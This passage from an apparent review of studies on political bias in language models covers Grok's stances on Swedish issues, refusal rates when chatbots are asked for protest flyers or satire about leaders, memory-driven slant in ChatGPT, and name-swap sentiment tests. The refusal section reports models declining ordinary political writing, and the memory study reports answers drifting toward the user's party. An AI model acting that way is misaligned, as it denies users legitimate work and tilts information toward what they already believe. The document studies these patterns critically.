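That last result is odd, since the proposals include both adopting the euro and leaving the European Union. The wording of the prompts probably explains it. One of the study's examples of a neutral prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for support. Two proposals about legal gender show how strong this pull was:

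| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

On average, the other five models supported both a further reform of legal gender (+0.83) and repeal of the existing reform (+0.79), while Grok opposed the first (−0.46) and supported the second (+1.92). If the wording adds the same amount to both scores, halving the difference between them removes that effect. The result is (0.83 − 0.79)/2 = +0.02 for the five models, which is almost exactly neutral, and (−0.46 − 1.92)/2 = −1.19 for Grok. The two proposals aren't perfect opposites, but a general tendency to argue for whatever the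 prompt mentions can't explain both of Grok's scores.

Following the prompt more literally could explain more of Grok's higher scores in the last three rows, because all three proposals would tighten the rules and Grok wrote one-sided support more often than any other model. The gender proposals are better evidence of a conservative lean because they point in opposite directions. In the press release, Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's texts with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. She may be right, but the study compared outputs and can't show where a lean came from.

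The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on the 97 issues for which they had party positions. They measured distance as the average absolute difference between a model's score and a party's position on each issue, with party positions coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties remained significant after Holm's correction.

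This measure favours parties with mild positions. A model that writes balanced text on every issue would score zero throughout. Its distance would be 2 from a party that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree" and 1 from a party that always chose the milder options, whichever sides the parties took. GPT's scores were close to zero on many issues, so it may be close to the Social Democrats partly because that party avoided strong answers. The "middle-ground" in the press release's title could describe either a model that avoids taking sides or one that goes left on some issues and right on others.

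The design is best suited to comparing models, because all six got identical requests. It supports the claim that Grok took more conservative positions than the others on several issues. The classifier still needs checking, because the two people due to label 540 of the texts have not finished.

Stance can also change with the language of the question. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. But no way of prompting changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

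*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses real posts instead of written proposals. It records whether models support or oppose 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from governing and opposition blocs in 23 countries. Support varied by model, country and political direction. Real posts resemble what people ask about, but they are difficult to match across blocs because governments tend to announce achievements and oppositions tend to complain. A model that supports positive posts more often could therefore seem to favour whoever is in power.

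### Refusals to criticize governments

In July 2026, news outlets covered the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of chatbots and world leaders, under headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, and one of the ten models tested was Meta's.

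The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each country it picked four targets, such as the head of state and the government as a whole. For each target, it asked the models for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts about violence against the target. With five repetitions, it collected 13,524 answers in March 2026.

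The models refused to write the flyer or limerick in 14% of cases for the countries with freer speech and 34% for the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models, as these eight show:

| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
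| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures don't measure tone, since a gentle joke about King Charles and a savage one both count as compliance. They do show how often a model produced some criticism when asked, because a flyer without any criticism counts as a refusal. "Western" in the headline is less accurate, because the freer group includes Japan and Taiwan, and the Board selected countries by their speech laws.

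The opinion questions gave more mixed results. Models were about equally likely to refuse them for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer countries, which would conflict with a claim that chatbots are generally kinder to autocrats. But they were also more likely to see no good reasons for protesting against the restrictive governments. Their answers on whether a government had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups.

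Individual models also favoured particular countries. DeepSeek V3.2 was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its answers, while Grok 4 Fast was favourable to them in 2% of its 60. DeepSeek R1, from the same Chinese company as V3.2, was favourable to China in 84% of its answers but to Turkey in only 2%, so a general tendency to avoid criticizing restrictive governments can't alone explain its answers on China.

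Concern for the user's safety is the most likely explanation other than deference. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% mentioned risk in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 answers that advised against protesting in a freer country. The Board points out that its requests came from Australia, where criticizing these governments is legal. But the flyer prompt began "There is a protest in" the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was there.

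Taiwan protects free speech but still had the fifth-highest refusal rate, mainly because of the two Claude models. Danger to users doesn't explain this, but sensitivity about China might. The Board also warns that the reasons a model gives for an answer are unreliable evidence of what caused it. Repeating the test with a user who says "I live in Brisbane" would help distinguish refusals caused by concern for the user's safety from those caused by deference to the government.

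The test has only ten countries, which limits its precision however many answers the models give. The Board's statistical model, which allows for this, estimates that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by compliant answers) were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The difference is therefore real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Slant in people's own accounts

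The studies discussed so far all sent their prompts from outside ordinary users' accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested ChatGPT in the accounts of 160 American users in the last days before the November midterms. The users lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT about the candidates, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

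The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told the memory setting. Asking twice with memory off gave the researchers a baseline for how much ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory.

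The gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers without memory. The answers also moved towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

The researchers found no substantial difference in tone. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, so a tester who compared only sentiment scores would probably have concluded that memory made no difference.

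Because the same person asked the same question under both settings, there is good evidence that memory caused the change, but it is less clear what in the memory did so. For example, if ChatGPT remembers that a user runs a small business and therefore says more about taxes, a judge might rate the answer as closer to the Republican side, even though ChatGPT was responding to the user's job rather than their party. The results are preliminary, and the evidence for a shift towards the user's side (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence for a larger difference in slant (p < 0.001).

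### How models rate other people's sentences

In another group of studies, researchers give the model a finished sentence and have it rate how positive the sentence is. This tests how the model judges text, not the tone of its own writing. A model might rate "Senator Hale met the flood victims" as positive and the same sentence about Senator Reyes as neutral, yet describe the two senators equally warmly when a voter asks about them. Such tests matter most to people who use models to analyse news or to judge other models' answers. They may also reveal associations that affect what a model writes, but confirming that requires a separate test.

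The name-swapping study by Elbouanani and colleagues is by far the largest. It used 450 sentences from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. The study put each of the 1,319 names into every sentence in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Seven models labelled every version, which gave nearly 25 million labels. The models were GPT-4o mini, Aya Expanse 32B, Mistral 7B, and a small and a large version of both Qwen and Llama 3.

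Their summary figure is the entropy of the labels that a sentence gets across all the names, averaged over the sentences:

inconsistency = (1/m) Σ H(Y<sub>i</sub>).

Here m is the number of sentences and Y<sub>i</sub> is the set of labels for sentence i. If the names never change the label, the inconsistency is zero. If a model calls a sentence neutral for 90% of the names and negative for the other 10%, the entropy of that sentence is 0.47 with base-2 logarithms. Inconsistency was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. The measure doesn't show which names get more positive labels, so the researchers also averaged the sentiment for each political group and found the advantage for the left and centre.

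The political differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. In Arabic, the small Llama model showed no significant bias against far-right politicians, while the large one did. Politicians with similar views got similar labels. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match, the pair of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris scored 0.90, and the pair of socialist leaders Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Olaf Scholz of Germany scored 0.92.

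Using fictional names removed most of the political differences, strong evidence that the models reacted to what they associate with the real politicians. As with the party labels in the test by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, this reaction may be reasonable, but it is an error when a tester wants to score only the wording.

BIPOLAR, by Filip and colleagues, applies the same idea to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Its statements cover 15 kinds of event, such as threats, cooperation and fighting, each in a positive and a negative version. Every statement appears once with Russia as the actor and once with Ukraine. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro rated the sentiment of each statement from 0 to 100. All five gave Ukraine higher average scores than Russia for both positive and negative events, and the gap was smallest for Llama.

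The published totals don't show how large the gap is. Filip and colleagues say they summed the absolute differences between the two countries' mean scores across the categories, and they report a total of 1,490 for Mistral on negative events. Two means on this scale can differ by at most 100, so the highest possible total for 15 categories is 1,500. To reach 1,490, Mistral would have had to score one country's negative events near 0 and the other's near 100 in every category. That isn't credible for a model that separated good events from bad ones more sharply than any other in the study, so the totals must be sums of something other than these differences.

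Although the statements have the same grammar, they aren't factually equivalent. Russia invaded Ukraine, so "Ukraine is attacking" can describe self-defence in a way that "Russia is attacking" can't. This explanation also fits one exception to the general pattern. All the models leaned towards Russia for the positive version of "fight", perhaps because news that Russia isn't fighting would be especially welcome. The study therefore supports the claim that the models rate the same action differently depending on the country, but not that they would do so without information about the war. Testing pairs of fictional countries, which Abboud and colleagues used as controls, would help to show how much of the difference comes from the war.

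### Where the results agree and where they conflict

Most of the studies of American and European politics find that models lean left, whether they score the tone of a model's text, its multiple-choice answers or its labels for other people's sentences. The direction of the lean is therefore fairly well established, at least for models up to early 2026. The studies don't show that the lean is unjustified, since a real difference between politicians' records could affect both the tone of a model's text and its labels.

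The size of the lean is much less certain, because it depends on which questions the tester asks. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of their 1,540 survey questions with partisan benchmarks, but on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. The models and the metric were the same, so the difference came from the choice of questions.

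Two different methods suggest that larger models are more biased. Elbouanani and colleagues found this for Qwen and Llama 3. Rozado used his four measures together to rank models from least to most biased, and larger versions ranked as more biased in every open model family he tested in several sizes. Gemma 1.1 ranks first with 2 billion parameters and 16th with 7 billion, while the three sizes of Llama 2 rank 4th, 9th and 11th. However, Claude 3 Opus ranks as less biased than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Small models may also write vaguer text, which would hide any bias without removing it.

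Results for Grok vary between studies. Rozado ranked an early version as the second least biased of 20 models, with a moderate left lean. In the Washington Post's test in June 2026, 40% of Grok 4.3's answers gave only left-leaning positions, while in the Swedish study Grok was the most conservative of six models on several issues. The last two results are for the same version, two months apart, so an update is unlikely to explain the difference. The Post counted positions on American questions, and the Swedish researchers compared Grok with other models on Swedish ones. A model can be to the right of its competitors and still give many left-leaning answers.

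Results may also depend on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues found no reliable preference for any Swedish party, but they report that in a similar test in the United States, all the models were closer to the Democrats. They suggest that Swedish politics is further left overall, which would put the same text nearer the middle. The number of parties could also contribute, since correcting for 28 pairs of parties makes the test much stricter than a single comparison between two.

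Studies seem to conflict on whether the prompt's language matters. Alali and colleagues found that models tend to side with the language of the prompt, but in BIPOLAR, translating the statement into Russian or Ukrainian barely changed the scores. A likely reason is the difference in tasks, since a model that has to choose a side has more room to adapt than one that rates a fixed sentence. BIPOLAR also translated only the statement in these prompts and left the instructions in English. The two studies used different models and disputes as well, so this explanation is a guess.

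Telling a model who is asking had larger effects. When Filip and colleagues told five models to answer as a citizen of Ukraine, the scores for positive statements about Russia fell sharply in all of them. Törnberg and Schimmel also saw large shifts when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. ChatGPT's memory changed answers by only about a tenth of a point. An explicit statement of identity is a much stronger hint than old conversations, and the BIPOLAR prompt told the models to play a role. Audits that state the user's politics may therefore exaggerate how much answers differ between ordinary users.

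Comparing these studies can't isolate a cause, because the model, date, questions and scorer usually change together. The largest gap in the evidence is on tone itself. Rozado's study is the only one of these to compare the sentiment of models' own text across a large set of politicians, and it tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other models that their makers have since replaced. The Swedish study and the Oversight Board's tested much newer models, but they recorded stance and refusals rather than tone.
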